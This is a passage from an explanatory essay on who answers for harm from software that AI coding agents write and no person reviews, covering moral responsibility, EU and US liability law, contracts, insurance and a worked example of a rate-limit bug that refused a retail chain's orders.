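Maximilian Kiener offers a different solution in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022). He argues that people can take responsibility for harm they did not culpably cause, somewhat as they can take on an obligation by making a promise. The kernel's sign-off works similarly. Whoever signs didn't write the code and may not be at fault for its bugs, but agrees beforehand to answer for the code. Such a promise is worth having only if the person is free to refuse it and able to keep it. An engineer who has to approve 40 changes a day or lose her job has not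 taken responsibility in Kiener's sense.

These replies make the gap fairly small in practice. Companies can decide in advance who must explain and repair any harm, and courts can award compensation without finding anyone blameworthy. Some harm may still be nobody's moral fault, but this was already true of software that people wrote.

### Osmani's factory with an owner

Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, argues from practice that a person has to take responsibility for whatever a factory ships. Osmani, a software engineer and author who runs his own small factory, doubts that people can read all the code agents now produce. He wants them to concentrate on what to build, the design of the system, the quality standard and the riskiest changes, and to leave machines the checks they can do faster and more reliably. But somebody still decides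 which checks to trust and when the evidence is good enough, and that person can't excuse a failure by saying that the agent wrote the code.

His best evidence is his own mistake. Claude added a feature for marking favourites to one of his projects. The tests passed, he tried it briefly in a browser, and he merged it. A couple of days later he wanted to change what happened when a user tapped the icon, and found that he couldn't explain how the feature worked. Although he owned the repository and had approved the change, he had to go through the code step by step before he could direct the agent.

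Ownership therefore requires more than entering a name in a field. In a conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Osmani said that keeping a human in the loop means keeping someone answerable, and that showing a person the output is not enough. Under the kernel's rule, he should not have submitted the favourites feature, because he could not have defended it.

Osmani also built a sample factory to add features to an app about movies. One feature took seven minutes. Another took 56 minutes and involved two rejections and a human decision. The factory correctly stopped an unclear task and asked for information, but he couldn't tell where to enter it. An owner needs a way to intervene as well as the authority to do so, and designers can easily overlook this when a system is meant to run without people.

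His argument about what owners should do is persuasive, but it rests on one experienced engineer's projects. He also says little about compensation. Even an owner who understands every line, and can explain the refused orders to the retail chain, probably can't compensate the chain for them.

### Gaps in liability, disclosure and contracts

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* examines StrongDM's factory from the customer's side. It finds that nobody knows who is liable for code that no human reviewed or what to tell customers about it, and that contracts have not changed to reflect such code.

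The essay overstates the liability gap. It asks whether the engineers, the AI provider or the company that sold the product would be liable for an error no person saw, and argues that existing law assumes someone looked at the work. A seller who promised working software breaks that promise if the software fails, whether or not anyone read the code. Strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on how carefully it was made. In a negligence case, shipping security software without reading the code could itself be the careless act. Claimants therefore have someone to sue, though they may find it hard to prove what went wrong.

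The disclosure gap is more serious. StrongDM could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, other agents tested it against replicas of outside services, and its satisfaction score was high enough, but the customer would have no accepted standard for judging that disclosure. Nobody has established what score is good enough for access control, or how to tell whether the testing agent shares the coding agent's blind spots. An auditor can confirm that the company followed its own process, which helps, but the customer must still decide whether the process is adequate.

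The essay is also right that sellers use the same contract disclaimers for unread code as they did when engineers reviewed every line. It suggests that a confident seller might instead offer a warranty based on satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios or the accuracy of the replicas. No one has done so, it says, because insurers can't price the risk and investors would see a warranty as taking on liability voluntarily.

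A warranty based on results in use, such as how many valid orders the service accepted, would be better than one based on test scores. The customer and the seller can both count those orders, but the customer can't check a satisfaction score, and the seller could raise it by choosing easier scenarios.

### EU product liability from December 9

Sellers will soon be less able to disclaim liability in the EU. The new directive on defective products covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament. EU countries have to put the directive into national law. Germany's version takes effect on December 9 and covers apps, software and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In a country that misses the deadline, people may have to rely on the old rules for a while, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private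 parties.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, however it is supplied. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) notes that the directive covers software as a service. The manufacturer is liable, even if it was not at fault, when the product lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. It cannot exclude this liability by contract, so the "as is" clauses that the Stanford essay criticizes have no effect on these claims. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers but not a company that builds the software into a product it sells.

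Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. If a factory-built photo app deletes a family's pictures, the family may have a claim. The retail chain has no claim because it is a company and has lost only money.

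Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be nearly impossible for a family facing a codebase that even its owner had never read, so the Directive helps claimants in two ways.

The first is disclosure. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Session logs, test results and approval records would be obvious things to request.

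The second is a set of presumptions, which the company can try to rebut. A court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and if proving them would be excessively difficult, for example because the case is technically complex.

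This gives companies mixed incentives to keep logs. They only have to disclose evidence they have, so a company that never kept records of its agents' sessions may avoid the first presumption, but it would also have little evidence to rebut the others. People can bring claims up to ten years after the product reached the market, or up to 25 years for some injuries that appear slowly, so a company that sells to consumers should keep its signed statements at least that long.

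A manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict this defence. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't defend itself by proving that none of its own staff had looked. A software factory may release several updates a day, and an update that the manufacturer controls can create new liability even if the original product was sound.

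The supplier of the coding agent is probably not liable for the photo app's defect under these rules. The manufacturer of a component can be liable along with the manufacturer of the product, but the agent is a tool used to write the app, not a component of it. The supplier could be liable if the app contained its model and the model deleted the pictures. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is itself a manufacturer, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that such a company is liable without fault for harm to people but not for money they lose.

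The European Commission had also proposed a directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Each country's law therefore still governs claims that depend on fault.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. It covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. A full notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability or within a month for an incident, according to The Brussels Times'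 *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

Most of the Act's other duties start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, check the outside components they use, keep a list of them, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

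None of these duties depends on whether a person wrote the code. They are easier for factories with good records to meet, because 72 hours is little time to find out which products contain a faulty module that nobody has read. The duties may also matter in court, since breaching mandatory safety rules can lead to a presumption that the product was defective.

The Act would probably not apply to the order service if customers reach it only over the web. It does cover remote processing that a product needs to work, so it would probably apply if the company also sold an ordering app or a till that depended on the service.

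The EU's AI Act does not list writing code as a high-risk use, so an ordinary software factory does not have to meet the duties for high-risk systems. If the factory builds a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, that system's provider has to document its design and testing and run a quality management system that covers development. An orchestrator could itself become high-risk if it rates employees' performance or assigns them work according to their behaviour. Suppliers of general-purpose models have to give technical information to companies that build the models into their own AI systems. That information could help a company choose a coding model, but it won't explain a particular change.

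### Why lost revenue falls to contract

The retail chain has lost money, but nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. EU product liability law does not cover it, and most US courts won't let a business recover it through a negligence claim either.

US negligence law requires a claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. One traditional test of carelessness comes from a 1947 case about a barge. A precaution is worth taking if its cost B is less than the probability of the harm P times the size of the loss L:

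B < P × L

Suppose a test with two accounts behind one address would have cost $200, the chance of this fault was 1%, and the loss was $90,000. The expected loss (P × L) was $900, more than the cost of the test, so skipping it was careless. The chain would still probably lose a negligence claim, because courts generally find no duty to protect other businesses from purely financial harm.

This is partly because such losses can keep spreading. When the chain can't place orders, its delivery company loses work, the drivers lose overtime, and the café where they eat sells fewer lunches. If all of them could sue, one bad line of code could bankrupt a careful company. The chain and the order service, however, have a contract and could have agreed in advance who bears the risk, and at what price.

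The seller usually writes the contract. It typically promises a minimum level of uptime, offers a small credit if the service falls short, excludes liability for lost profits and caps its total liability at a year's fees. Courts mostly enforce such terms between businesses, but New York courts won't let a grossly negligent party rely on them, and German law makes it hard to exclude liability for gross negligence in standard terms. A customer who is concerned about code that no one has read should therefore negotiate before signing, and ask for a promise about how the company reviews changes, a right to see the records after a failure, and a higher liability cap.

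### Indemnities and insurance

A company that has to compensate its customer may hope to recover the money from the model's supplier. The large AI suppliers offer business customers indemnities, which are promises to cover losses from particular kinds of claim, but mostly for claims that the model's output infringes copyright. A copyright indemnity would not cover losses from a faulty rate limit. The suppliers' standard terms also tend to make customers responsible for checking output and to limit damages to recent fees. Under such a limit, a company that spent $30,000 on the model last year could expect to recover no more than that, even if it proved the model was defective.

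Insurance is less certain than it used to be. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage and would not normally have paid for refused orders anyway. Professional liability insurance for technology companies is more relevant, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for it that applies to almost any use of AI. A company with that clause might have no cover for anything its factory produces.

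The system-failure coverage in a cyber policy may pay for the company's own lost sales, but usually only after a waiting period. If that period is eight hours, the company can claim for two hours of a ten-hour failure.

The Stanford essay is still largely right that insurers have no category for software that no person has read. The AICPA and an insurance company are developing a certification for AI agents that could eventually give insurers one. Until then, a company should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers changes that no person reviewed, because failing to disclose the practice could give the insurer a reason not to pay.

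### One day of refused orders

Suppose, with invented figures, that the retail chain's 200 shops together send two orders a second for ten hours, or 72,000 orders. Each shop is well within its own limit, but they share one bucket, which starts with 10 tokens and refills at one a second. The service therefore accepts 10 + 36,000 = 36,010 orders and refuses 35,990. The shops place about half of the refused orders later. The chain loses the other 18,000 or so and, at $5 profit each, about $90,000.

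Who answers inside the company depends mostly on records from before the merge:

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The ticket | Whether Ada defined a client as an account |
| The agent's session | Whether the agent noticed the ambiguity, and what it read |
| Test results for the exact commit | Whether anyone tested two accounts behind one address |
| The approval | What the approver saw, and how many other changes were waiting |
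| The policy in force at the gate | Whether the change went through the checks it should have |

Suppose the ticket said only "client", the tests used one account, and the approver dealt with 38 changes that day. Ada should have defined the word and can still do so. The approver had about ten minutes for each change and no information about the chain's network, so blaming the approver would clearly make them a moral crumple zone. The pipeline's owner set that workload and did not require a realistic test for code that can refuse orders. The owner should do most of the explaining, reduce the workload and require such a test.

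The session log could change this. If the agent had written that shops might share an address and asked what to do, and the harness had discarded the question, whoever set up the harness would be at fault. If Ada had seen the question and told the agent to carry on, she would bear much more responsibility.

Who pays depends on the contract. Suppose the chain pays $5,000 a month and gets a 10% credit, or $500, for a day's outage. It might not get even that. The service answered every request that day, although half of its answers were refusals, so there would be no outage under a contract that measures uptime by whether the service responds. The exclusion of lost profits blocks the rest of the claim. Without it, the limit of a year's fees would still cap the claim at $60,000.

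The chain could get past both clauses by proving gross negligence, which takes more than an honest mistake in one line of code. It would help the chain if the company's monitoring had reported thousands of refusals by 9:15 and nobody had acted until evening, or if someone had switched off a required test to meet a deadline. The server logs, the alerts and the history of the gate's settings would matter more than anything the agent wrote. If the company had warranted that the service would accept 99.9% of valid orders each day, the chain would need only the server logs to show that half of its orders failed, and would not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

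The result would be different if the shops were pharmacies and a patient became seriously ill because an order for insulin did not go through. A US court could consider negligence, since the harm is physical. In the EU, the patient might have a product liability claim against the company, though a court would have to decide whether the order service was a defective product and whether the refusal caused the illness. The company's contract with the pharmacies could not take that claim away.

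The records that clear the approver may also help the chain's lawyers show that the company overloaded its reviewers, so some companies will be tempted to keep fewer records. They can shorten their retention periods in advance, within legal limits, but US courts can penalize a company that destroys relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. After a day of refused orders, a company should expect a lawsuit and suspend automatic deletion of its agents' logs.
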